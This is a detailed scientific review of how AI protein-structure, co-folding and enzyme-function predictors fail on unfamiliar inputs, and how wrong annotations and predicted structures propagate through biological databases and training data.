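In *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?*, Makhatadze describes laboratory measurements of a mutant of U1A, a small RNA-binding protein. Four of its residues were replaced with ionisable ones, which can carry an electric charge. The mutant contains at least twice as much helix as normal U1A, and three copies of it join together, whereas normal U1A stays single. But AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predicted a structure within 1 ångström of the normal one. They also put two of the new residues deep in the oily core, although charged groups are much more stable in water and so normally sit on the surface.

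Makhatadze then used a computer to generate thousands of sequences with changes at some or all of the twelve core positions. Most of the predicted structures kept the U1A fold with ionisable residues buried inside it, and two other proteins gave similar results. The structures quickly rearranged to expose those residues in short simulations of the forces between atoms.

The laboratory evidence is therefore limited to one variant's helix content and the number of its chains that join together. The evidence on the other sequences is computational and depends on a well-established chemical rule and on simulations, which have their own errors.

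RPI (2026), Makhatadze's university, made a broader claim in its July press release on his *PNAS* paper about the same four tools, saying that leading tools "routinely generate results that are physically and chemically impossible". "Routinely" fits the altered sequences, but according to Makhatadze's preprint, the tools perform extremely well on natural ones. "Impossible" is also too strong, because some natural proteins do bury a charged residue, though this makes them less stable. The four tools do not include AlphaFold 3.

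According to the release, every tool's estimates of its own accuracy were also too high. Sequences that nobody has made have no measured structures to compare with the predictions, so for them this claim can rest only on how implausible the predictions are.

### Ligands in ruined binding sites

Co-folding models, which predict a protein and its ligand together, allow a more specific test. A chemist can remove the contacts that hold a ligand in its pocket and see whether the model still puts the ligand there. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*.

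Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They tried three replacements for all 11 residues in contact with ATP: glycine, which has almost no side chain; phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily; and residues as unlike the originals as possible. To check what should happen, they simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how often ATP would remain bound.

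In the glycine version, all four models left ATP in place. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because ATP was also bound 42% of the time in the simulation, compared with 61% for the normal enzyme. In simulations of the other two versions, ATP did not bind at all. Yet when the pocket was full of phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left ATP entirely inside it, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved ATP but kept it nearby. With the dissimilar residues, all four models kept ATP in the original site. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

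The complex of CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four models behaved the same way on MEK1, an enzyme whose complex was not. Masters and colleagues then used AlphaFold 3 to test the three changes on 285 measured complexes. The ligand stayed in place in more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly. A confidence score above 80 did little to rule out this error. Among complexes that scored this high, the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its original position in 78% of the unmodified proteins and in 42% to 52% of the disrupted ones. The researchers found no feature that identified vulnerable complexes in advance, after checking several that included protein family, pocket size and the number of training examples. They ran simulations only for the individual examples, so some of the 285 disrupted pockets may still bind their ligand weakly.

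The researchers also changed ligands. ATP has a negatively charged tail that sits in a positively charged part of the pocket. When they gave ATP a positively charged tail, which the pocket should repel, all four models at first kept the tail in place. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out only after the researchers added three positive charges.

In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the contacts that hold it in an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first group. They treat this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time at that point, so Chai-1 probably moved it too early. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually. Both models respond to chemical changes, but their responses do not follow the strength of the forces.

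### Mirror-image errors

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. The two forms can behave very differently in the body, so chemists specify which one they mean when they enter a ligand into AlphaFold 3. The model sometimes returns the other form. Its developers reported a chirality violation rate of 4.4% on PoseBusters, a standard set of protein–ligand complexes.

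Error rates are much higher for other molecules. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* (Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 30% to 40% for small-molecule ligands in larger datasets. The team also inspected 900 AlphaFold 3 models of 15 sugar chains by hand and found at least one structural error in 85.8% of the models. Most of the errors were wrong chirality, but some models had false double bonds or flattened rings.

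The difference between 4.4% and 85.8% arises partly because sugar chains have many chiral centres, any of which can be wrong. A chain of five simple sugars has about 25. If the model got each one wrong 5% of the time, independently, 72% of such chains would contain at least one error. Luthfi and colleagues also modelled sugars alone or with proteins that do not bind them, and errors were less common when the protein was one that does. Their figure therefore overstates the error rate in ordinary use, but it shows that the 4.4% rate does not apply to sugars.

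Peptides built from D-amino acids, the mirror images of the usual ones, interest drug designers because the body breaks them down more slowly. *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* reports 3,255 experiments on these peptides. Luthfi and colleagues give the chirality error rate in these experiments as 51%, about what random guessing would produce. *HighRes_Builder*, a 2026 paper on modelling unusual residues, reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turned D-amino acids into the ordinary form. Goddard and Croll (2026) found the same kind of error with lactic acid, a very small molecule with a single chiral centre. They asked for one form and got the other in three of five predictions.

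Unlike a missing second fold, a chirality error is easy to detect in most small molecules, because software can compare the output with the form the user requested. Newer models also make fewer of these errors. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers the prediction towards physically reasonable structures, cut chirality errors in the sugar study to 1%. But 22.1% of its predicted structures had improperly built sugar units, a fault that was rare in AlphaFold 3's output. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* reports improved treatment of chirality in RosettaFold-3, a more recent model.

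### Overlap between training and test data

Benchmarks can miss such failures because their test cases often resemble the training data. Developers usually test a model on structures released after its training cut-off, but a new PDB entry may show a well-known protein with a slightly modified version of a well-known ligand. A model can predict that structure correctly by reproducing what was in its training data.

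Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure the effect. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after September 2021, the training cut-off for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. For each system, they searched the training data for the closest match. Their similarity score, from 0 to 100, multiplies how much of the binding pocket the systems share by how closely the ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. A high score requires a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket.

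All four models became less accurate as the complexes became less similar to the training data. A conventional docking program given the correct protein structure did about equally well across the range, so the unfamiliar complexes were not inherently harder. For the most familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the closest training example was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 by the usual 2-ångström criterion.

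By this measure, 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters have a similarity above 50. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right on 80% of familiar complexes and 30% of unfamiliar ones. It would score about 74% on a test set that is 87% familiar, but 55% on an even mixture. A chemist working on a new kind of molecule should expect accuracy closer to 30%.

Developers try to remove such overlap, but the usual filters miss much of it. AlphaFold 3's developers used thresholds of 40% for protein sequence identity and 85% for ligand similarity. Proteins from the same family can fall below the first threshold and still have nearly the same binding pocket, and ligands that fall below the second can occupy that pocket in nearly the same way.

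The same weakness can appear in blind tests. In a recent community challenge on antiviral targets, several co-folding entries placed more than 80% of ligands correctly. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* notes that a simple method that fitted each new ligand onto known ones reached about 70%. Anyone with the earlier structures could therefore have achieved most of this success.

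More data has not yet solved the problem. Boltz-2, which has a training cut-off of June 2023, was trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this made more of the test cases similar to the training data but did not noticeably improve accuracy on the dissimilar ones. Boltz-1x produced more physically reasonable structures, but its accuracy showed the same decline as similarity to the training data fell.

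### Accurate poses for new Mac1 ligands

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a drug project. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested co-folding models on their own unpublished structures, which were certainly absent from the training data. They had measured how 551 small molecules (ligands) bind to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. For 489 ligands, the measurements were clear enough to judge the predicted pose, meaning the ligand's position and orientation.

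AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured pose. Boltz-2 placed 53%, although its training data had a later cut-off, and the docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%. DOCK3.7 had to fit every ligand into one measured structure of the protein, as it would in practice. The models did about as well on ligands chemically unlike any in the training data as on similar ones, and they placed some of the unfamiliar ligands within 1 ångström. AlphaFold 3's confidence score for the ligand ranked a correct pose above an incorrect one about three times out of four.

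This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, probably mostly because the two studies measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of ligands, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared the pocket and the way the ligand sits in it. Every Mac1 ligand binds in the same pocket, and up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the training cut-offs. Most of the new ligands also belong to four chemical groups that make similar contacts. A ligand can therefore have a new chemical structure and still bind in a way that appears many times in the model's training data. Kim and colleagues warn that the earlier structures may have inflated the results.

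The predictions were much worse for the protein itself. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop beside the pocket had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. In another 19, the backbone had twisted. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists, but also predicted the twist in eight structures that didn't have it. Packing in the crystal may have caused some of these changes. AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly in a pocket of the wrong shape, so a good pose does not show that the surrounding protein is right.

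All the Mac1 ligands bind, but a chemist looking for new drugs usually doesn't know which molecules bind. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested whether the scores could separate binders from non-binders. They used molecules that earlier teams had selected by docking against three other proteins and then tested in the laboratory. The table shows how often each score ranked the binder higher in 100 random pairs of a binder and a non-binder, where guessing would give 50.

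| Target | Molecules tested | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | AlphaFold 3 ligand pLDDT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 56.1 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 60.5 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71 | about 71 | 46.4 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to useless for this purpose. This is not surprising, since its developers trained it to estimate the accuracy of a structure. But a user could easily read a confident pose as a sign that the molecule binds. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting how strongly a ligand binds, did about as well as docking. The comparison somewhat favours docking, because researchers had used docking to select the molecules.

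The Mac1 results and the failures on altered or unfamiliar complexes are consistent with a model that has learned which contacts recur in the PDB better than it has learned the forces behind them. Such a model is well suited to placing another ligand in a well-studied pocket, provided the ligand is known to bind. The evidence gives much less support for relying on it when the pocket changes shape, when mutations alter the residues that hold the ligand, or when the question is whether a molecule binds at all.

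## How wrong annotations spread through protein databases

A wrong prediction misleads the people who look it up, but it does more damage once a database stores it as a fact about one protein and software copies it to others. Biologists have seen this happen for decades with annotations, the database notes that describe each protein's function. Most annotations are predictions too. Estimates of the share of UniProt proteins with any link to experimental data range from less than 0.5% to 15% (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*).

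### How software copies a function

Annotation transfer begins with an experiment. Researchers purify a protein, show what it does and publish the result. A database curator then records the function from the paper in a standard vocabulary. When someone sequences a new genome, a program compares each of its proteins with those already in the database. If it finds a close enough match, it copies the recorded function to the new protein. The new entry can then serve as a match for proteins in the next genome.

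Copying a function from a close relative usually works, and no laboratory could test every protein. But similarity to the original protein weakens along a chain of copies. Suppose protein B has the same residue as protein A at 60% of positions, and C has the same residue as B at 60%. If the differences fall in different places, C matches A at only 20% of positions. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, put the level needed to transfer function with confidence well above 25%. A program that compared C with A directly would have no good reason to copy the function.

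Corrections spread slowly between databases. *ENZYMAP* (Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues, 2014) describes a Nipah virus surface protein that closely resembles a family of viral enzymes, with more than 50% sequence similarity and a measured structure within 2 ångströms of a real member's. The protein is not an enzyme and only helps the virus attach to cells, but Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt, listed it as one until 2008. Six years later, the PDB still did. Copied sequences go out of date in a similar way, including some used for predictions in the AlphaFold Database.

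### EC numbers and paralogs

Databases record an enzyme's function as an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, whose four parts run from general to specific. Silveira and colleagues give the example of trypsin, a digestive enzyme numbered 3.4.21.4. The 3 means that trypsin uses water to break a chemical bond, and the first 4 means that this bond joins two residues of a protein. The 21 means that it cuts in the middle of a chain with the help of a serine residue. The final 4 identifies trypsin, which cuts next to lysine or arginine. When curators know only the general reaction, they replace the last part with a dash.

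An EC number describes a reaction, so unrelated proteins can share a number and close relatives can have different ones. Among relatives, paralogs cause the most trouble. They arise when a cell accidentally duplicates a gene. One copy can keep the original function while the other gradually takes on a new one, and a change of a few residues may be enough. The two proteins still look alike in a sequence comparison.

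*E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, has a family of such enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars. They carry out the same type of reaction on different sugars, so their EC numbers share the first three parts and differ in the fourth. Copying the full number from one enzyme to another therefore identifies the wrong sugar, even though the reaction type is correct. Most software that annotates new genomes does not account for this, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues report that it can mislabel up to 80% of a family's members as a result.

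### Misannotation before deep learning

In the best-known survey of the problem, from 2009, Schnoes and colleagues examined 37 enzyme families with experimentally established functions. Silveira and colleagues summarise the results. Swiss-Prot's error rate was near zero for most families but about 70% for one. In three large databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation, between 5% and 63% of annotations were wrong, depending on the group of enzymes. In one of these, GenBank NR, the error rate rose from almost zero in 1999 to about 40% in 2005. The most common mistake was to give a protein the specific function of a relative too distant to share it.

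Schnoes and colleagues relied on existing knowledge, which limited them to well-studied families. Rembeza and Engqvist tested a less familiar enzyme class, EC 1.1.3.15, in the laboratory. Its members use oxygen to oxidise small acids such as lactate. In 2017, BRENDA, a leading enzyme database, listed 1,058 distinct sequences in this class, but only 17 had experimental evidence or a curator's confirmation of it. Fourteen of those 17 came from plants, animals and other eukaryotes, whereas over 90% of the class was bacterial.

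The researchers selected 122 sequences to represent the whole class and produced the proteins in *E. coli*. They could test the 65 that dissolved. Of these, 24 contained the domain found in every previously characterised member, and 14 of the 24 worked as expected. The other 41 lacked the domain. Six of them acted on a single acid, unlike the known enzymes, which accept many, and the rest were inactive or gave inconsistent results. Further tests identified four different activities among the proteins without the domain.

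The estimate that at least 78% of the class's annotations are wrong is based on the 78% of its proteins that lack the domain. The researchers did not test most of these proteins, and some that seemed inactive may have folded badly in *E. coli*. But the missing domain, the low similarity to known members and the other activities all suggest that these proteins are misannotated. The estimate also excludes proteins that have the domain, although some of those probably belong in other classes too.

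Two old mistakes may explain how the wrong proteins came to be listed in EC 1.1.3.15. Scientists first described one of the enzymes as an oxidase, which passes electrons to oxygen, when it is really a dehydrogenase, which passes them to another molecule. Similar proteins then seem to have been given the same EC number. The second mistake was to place another enzyme in EC 1.1.3.1, a class that the numbering authority later merged into EC 1.1.3.15. Rembeza and Engqvist call both explanations speculative.

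The class grew from 1,058 sequences in 2017 to 1,659 in 2019, and the share without the expected domain rose to 87%. (The paper gives 601 as the earlier size, but that is the difference between its two counts.) The number of sequences with the domain fell by 11, so all the growth came from proteins that probably have a different function.

A wider comparison suggests that this class is an extreme case of a common problem. Rembeza and Engqvist clustered BRENDA's sequences and found that 17.8% of the roughly 5.3 million representative sequences shared less than a quarter of their residues with any characterised enzyme in their class. Among lipases, the figure was 54.7%. Low similarity makes the evidence for a label weaker, but unrelated enzymes can catalyse the same reaction, so these figures don't measure how many labels are wrong.

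### A simple model of copying

A short calculation shows how small error rates can build up. Let *w* be the share of wrong labels in one generation of database entries. Before the next generation copies them, curators correct a share *c* of the wrong labels. Copying then turns a share *e* of the right labels into wrong ones, for instance by giving a protein its paralog's function. The share of wrong labels in the next generation is

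$$w' = w(1-c) + (1-w)e$$

Suppose 5% of annotations are wrong at the start, and each round of copying introduces errors into a fraction *e* = 2% of the correct ones. Without correction, 6.9% are wrong after one round and 22% after ten, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. If curators correct a fraction *c* = 5% of the wrong annotations in each round, 17% are wrong after ten rounds, and the share eventually levels off at *e*/(*c* + *e*), or about 29%.

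That final level does not depend on the starting share of wrong labels, so a database that began with perfect data would reach the same level. Keeping the share at 5% would require curators to correct 38% of the wrong labels in every round. Shortening the chains of copied labels is more effective than correcting them. If every label came directly from one of the original proteins, the share would stay at 6.9% however large the database became.

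The model assumes that each generation copies only from the one before, that *e* and *c* never change, that programs copy wrong labels as often as right ones, and that a wrong label never becomes right by accident. Real databases mix direct and indirect copies, which slows the build-up of errors. But in EC 1.1.3.15 the wrong labels multiplied while the right ones did not, so errors built up faster there than they would have with equal copying.

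Correction rates are hard to measure, but Silveira and colleagues counted how often EC numbers changed at all. Across 44 releases of Swiss-Prot, the number differed in about one of every 335 comparisons between an entry and its next version. In TrEMBL, the part of UniProt that nobody reviews by hand, it differed in about one of every 3,900 for one pair of releases. Some changes only added detail or followed a renumbering, so corrections were rarer. A round of copying may span many releases, but these figures give little reason to expect a high value of *c* in TrEMBL, where most annotations are stored.

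### AI predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins

Deep learning seemed to offer an alternative to copying annotations, because a network might learn what makes an enzyme work and recognise functions that similarity searches miss. About a quarter of *E. coli*'s proteins still have no precisely known function. DeepECTransformer is a network that predicts EC numbers from sequences. Its developers applied it to 453 of these proteins, tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported in *Nature Communications* that all three were confirmed.

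De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked every prediction by hand, using five databases and the published literature.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---:|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Implausible repeats of the same EC number | 126 |

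Of the predictions, 166 (37%) were correct and 245 (54%) were inconsistent with the evidence. Most of the correct ones were not new to biologists. UniProt listed the same EC number for 121 of them, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version used for the training data. Even the three that UniProt lacked had support in earlier publications that its curators had missed.

In 42 cases the network made a familiar error and gave a protein the function of a paralog. Other errors would have been obvious to a microbiologist. The network labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce. It gave another the function of a known *E. coli* enzyme, but bacteria without the known enzyme lose that activity completely, so the second protein cannot supply it.

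The repeats are less like ordinary copying errors. The network labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, which bacteria use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, so a program that copies labels from similar sequences would have had no such label to copy. Experiments had already shown that eight of them do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the network defaulted to labels that were common in its training data. They also estimated how much each residue had influenced the output. In correct predictions a few residues stood out, often at known active sites, but in wrong ones hardly any did. A score based on this difference might have helped users spot the errors, although the researchers did not test one.

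The 54% comes from a single network applied to proteins that other methods had already failed on, so it is not a general error rate for such models. The same network did well on its ordinary test set. For half of the rejected predictions, the evidence against them is implausible repetition and a lack of family resemblance, rather than an experiment refuting each one. But new predictions would be most valuable for unknown proteins, and on these the model was wrong more often than right.

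### YciO and the difficulty of correcting a published claim

YciO was one of the three proteins tested in the laboratory. The network had predicted that it has the same function as TsaC, an enzyme that carries out the first step in a chemical modification of transfer RNA, the molecules that bring amino acids to a growing protein chain. The developers mixed YciO with the starting materials in a test tube and detected the expected product. But YciO made only 0.14 nanomoles per litre per minute, while TsaC makes 2.8 micromoles under similar conditions, 20,000 times as much.

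Experiments on living bacteria had already ruled out the shared function. Thomas (2025) explains in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that *E. coli* needs TsaC to survive even when researchers make it produce extra YciO. The two proteins are probably paralogs with nearly the same active site, so the trace of activity may be left over from a common ancestor. YciO also has a large positively charged patch that TsaC lacks, and in many species its gene lies beside one for an enzyme that processes ribosomal RNA. YciO's real function may therefore involve a different kind of RNA.

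A sensitive test can easily produce this kind of false confirmation. Rembeza and Engqvist detected oxidase activity in four enzymes that work 50 to 100 times faster as dehydrogenases. Showing that a protein can carry out a reaction does not establish that the cell uses it that way. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted one of DeepECTransformer's other two confirmed predictions and judged the second uncertain because no genetic evidence supported the laboratory result.

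De Crécy-Lagard found the error largely by luck. She had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and recognised the mistake when she read the paper, which led her to check the other predictions. According to Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, she contacted the developers and the journal and assembled a team, whose critique was rejected several times before another journal published it. This second-hand account does not give the journals' reasons for rejecting the critique. Meanwhile, the original paper had drawn 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention.

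This error does not seem to have spread to UniProt. In the critique's comparison, the database still listed the protein as "Uncharacterized protein YciO", with no EC number. Thomas worries more about wrong functions in UniProt becoming training data for later models.

### AI models that exposed old errors

Programs that learn regularities can also reveal mistakes that people have copied for years. An early example involved protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other proteins. Most attach it to the amino acids serine and threonine, and others to tyrosine. Andorf, Dobbs and Honavar (2007), in *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations*, trained a program on 330 human kinases to tell the types apart. Its predictions matched the database labels for 89% of the human proteins but only 15% of 244 mouse ones. The two rates should have been similar, because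 most mouse kinases are more than 90% identical to their human counterparts.

The researchers therefore examined the mouse labels and traced 211 of them to one large genome project. Of these, 201 conflicted with UniProt, whereas the program's predictions matched UniProt for 205. The researchers also found 136 rat kinases whose labels came from the faulty mouse entries. Someone comparing the two species would have seen that the labels agreed and might have taken this as confirmation. The evidence against the mouse labels is indirect, since not all of UniProt's labels come from experiments, but the mouse kinases' close similarity to human ones makes it strong.

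Errors have also spread through reference tables in chemistry. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points when its predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a reference database more than 75 years old. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but the original papers showed that the errors were in the database. Some inaccurate values had passed from century-old studies into modern reference works.

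Earlier work followed the same steps. In *Predicting physical properties of alkanes with neural networks* (2019), researchers modelled the flash points of alkanes, simple hydrocarbons found in fuels. They flagged values more than two standard errors from the expected value. Tracing these to their sources confirmed that the entries for molecules with 20 to 26 carbon atoms were wrong. *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements* likewise used neural networks to find suspect handbook values, then checked them against the original literature.

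In all these cases, researchers need to check the original source. If they deleted every value that disagreed with their model, the model would appear to improve whether or not the values were wrong. A disagreement shows only that the model or the database is wrong. For three neighbouring *E. coli* genes, DeepECTransformer disagreed with UniProt, and experiments supported UniProt.

Such checks also depend on most of the data being right. A few bad boiling points stand out from a smooth trend, but in a class like EC 1.1.3.15, where most labels are probably wrong, a model trained on the labels would learn the errors as the normal pattern and might flag the correct entries instead. Undetected errors can also have a disproportionate influence. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out that a search for the material with the highest predicted value of some property is especially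 likely to pick out erroneous data, because values that are wrongly high rank near the top.

### How databases label predicted functions

UniProt's main safeguard is to separate manually reviewed entries, in Swiss-Prot, from unreviewed ones, in TrEMBL. When Rembeza and Engqvist wrote, Swiss-Prot had only 0.3% as many entries as TrEMBL. An entry can also show that a protein's function is uncertain, through a name such as "Putative acid–amine ligase YgiC" or a dash in an incomplete EC number. UniProt now uses a language model called ProtNLM to predict names for some proteins. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite it as an example of how routinely such models are now used to extend known functions to related proteins.

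A label is useful only if it is copied along with the annotation. BRENDA takes its predicted functions from both parts of UniProt. UniProt's pages link to information on a protein's family and domains, which could alert a reader that a supposed oxidase lacks the usual oxidase domain, but a reader can't tell this from the EC number alone.

The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions, gives each annotation a code for the type of evidence behind it. The faulty mouse kinase labels carried the code for a computational analysis reviewed by a human. That code was accurate even though the labels were probably wrong, and it helped Andorf and colleagues trace the labels to a common source. The rat entries recorded which mouse proteins their labels came from, so the researchers could identify all 136 that needed correcting.

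## When predictions become training data or shape experiments

Agreement between two models, which researchers usually take as confirmation, is weaker evidence if one model was trained on the other's output. The same is true of agreement between a model and an experiment if the experimenters used the model's prediction to interpret their data. Both practices are now routine in structural biology.

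### Self-distillation

AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own predictions, through a procedure called self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

A network can learn from its own answers when it has to reproduce them from less evidence. The first network worked from full alignments of related sequences. The second had to reach the same structures from only part of each alignment and cropped pieces of each protein, which made it considerably more accurate on measured proteins.

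For *NeoaPred*, a tool for finding protein fragments that provoke an immune response, researchers predicted 48,930 complexes and kept only the 7,860 with a pLDDT of at least 92. In their tests, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.72 with true accuracy, close to the figures for AlphaFold. Such a filter removes most bad predictions but lets confident errors through, and the next network learns these as if they were measurements.

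Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, for a different reason. Diffusion models tend to generate plausible structure where a protein has none, whereas AlphaFold-Multimer draws disordered regions as long extended loops. After training on these predictions, AlphaFold 3 also produced such loops and generated much less false structure. The loops are not real shapes either, but they are a useful convention for showing disorder.

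The number of predicted structures used in training has since grown. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model trained on 26.5 million structures, of which 180,540 came from the PDB and the rest were AlphaFold 2 predictions. Half the examples drawn during training still came from the PDB, so a measured structure appeared, on average, about 150 times as often as a predicted one. SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in a standard benchmark, but its developers had also enlarged the network, so the result does not show how much the predictions contributed. *SimpleFold* (2025), which describes another model trained on both measured and predicted structures, calls the use of such large predicted collections understudied.

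### Model collapse

The best-known warning about this practice comes from research on text and image generators. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output, an effect they called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and training may not find the best approximation the model could represent.

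A bell curve shows the effect of sampling alone. Suppose someone estimates the mean and spread of 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, fits a curve to those, and continues. Each fit shifts the mean slightly, and nothing pulls it back. After *t* rounds with *n* values each, the root-mean-square drift is

$$\text{drift}=\sigma\sqrt{t/n}$$

where σ is the original standard deviation. With 100 values, the drift after 100 rounds equals one full standard deviation. The curve also narrows, typically to about 60% of its original width, so values that were once merely unusual almost never appear.

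Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. Whether one of Shumailov's own experiments showed collapse depends on the definition. In it, a small language model trained on its predecessors' text got worse at first and then levelled off, with an error measure 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

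The main reply concerns whether the original data are kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) either replaced the training data with each generation's output or added that output to the real data and all earlier output. Language models got steadily worse when the data were replaced, but stayed as good or improved when the data accumulated. The team saw a similar contrast over eight generations of a model that predicts the shapes of drug-like molecules, although almost all the damage from replacement came in the first generation trained on synthetic data.

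They also proved the difference for a simple linear model. If the first model's error is *E*, the error after *n* generations is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=nE,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}\le E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<1.65\,E$$

When data accumulate, generation *i*'s output makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, and the error it adds is proportional to the square of that fraction. After ten generations, the error has risen by at most 55%, whereas it would be ten times as large if each generation's output had replaced the earlier data.

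Accumulating data does not remove all harm. In Gerstgrasser's experiments with faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the reply, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

### Why filtered structure predictions are a different case

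Developers of structure predictors keep the PDB in their training data, so the replacement experiments do not match their practice. They also start from natural sequences and predict only the structures, which preserves much of nature's variety. Severe collapse therefore looks unlikely. However, the filter removes some variety by discarding proteins that were difficult for the older model, and the theory of accumulation does not cover filtering.

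Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied that case using a linear model in which a verifier accepts a synthetic data point only if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0, the first model estimates 2.6 from too little data, and the verifier is biased towards 2.1. Filtering at first moves the estimate closer to the true slope, but over many rounds the estimate settles at 2.1. A stricter filter changes how fast the estimate reaches 2.1, but not the final value.

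This seems the best guide to structure prediction, though the problem is worse there because the verifier isn't independent. Yi and colleagues consider an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model. In self-distillation, the confidence score comes from the same network as the structure and is learned from the same archive. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming, where checks that code compiles or runs track its correctness but a model's own assessment does not.

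### Direct tests of training on predicted structures

Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, measured how much worse inverse folding models perform when trained on predicted structures instead of experimental ones. Inverse folding is a step in protein design in which a model receives a backbone and proposes a sequence that should fold into it. The team trained the same models once on PDB structures and once on matching AlphaFold structures with pLDDT above 70. They then tested all of them on experimental backbones, counting how many residues of the natural sequence each model recovered.

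| Design model | Trained on PDB (%) | Trained on AlphaFold structures (%) | Trained on corrected AlphaFold structures (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StructGNN | 32.6 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| GraphTrans | 32.8 | 27.1 | 30.6 |
| GVP | 34.8 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3 | 26.5 | 35.2 |
| PiFold | 43.7 | 17.7 | 35.4 |

The predicted and measured structures differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, yet PiFold lost more than half its performance. The models that performed best on real data lost the most. Tan and colleagues traced the problem to local geometry. Bond lengths and backbone angles vary less in AlphaFold's structures than in measured ones, and a sensitive model comes to rely on that regularity. Filtering predictions by confidence does little to help, because a very accurate prediction can still be too regular.

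The last column shows a partial remedy. The team trained a small network to repair PDB backbones in which they had deliberately misplaced some atoms, then ran AlphaFold's structures through it. This recovered about two thirds of PiFold's loss and barely changed the overall shapes. The repair depends on measured structures, so it is another way of adding real data.

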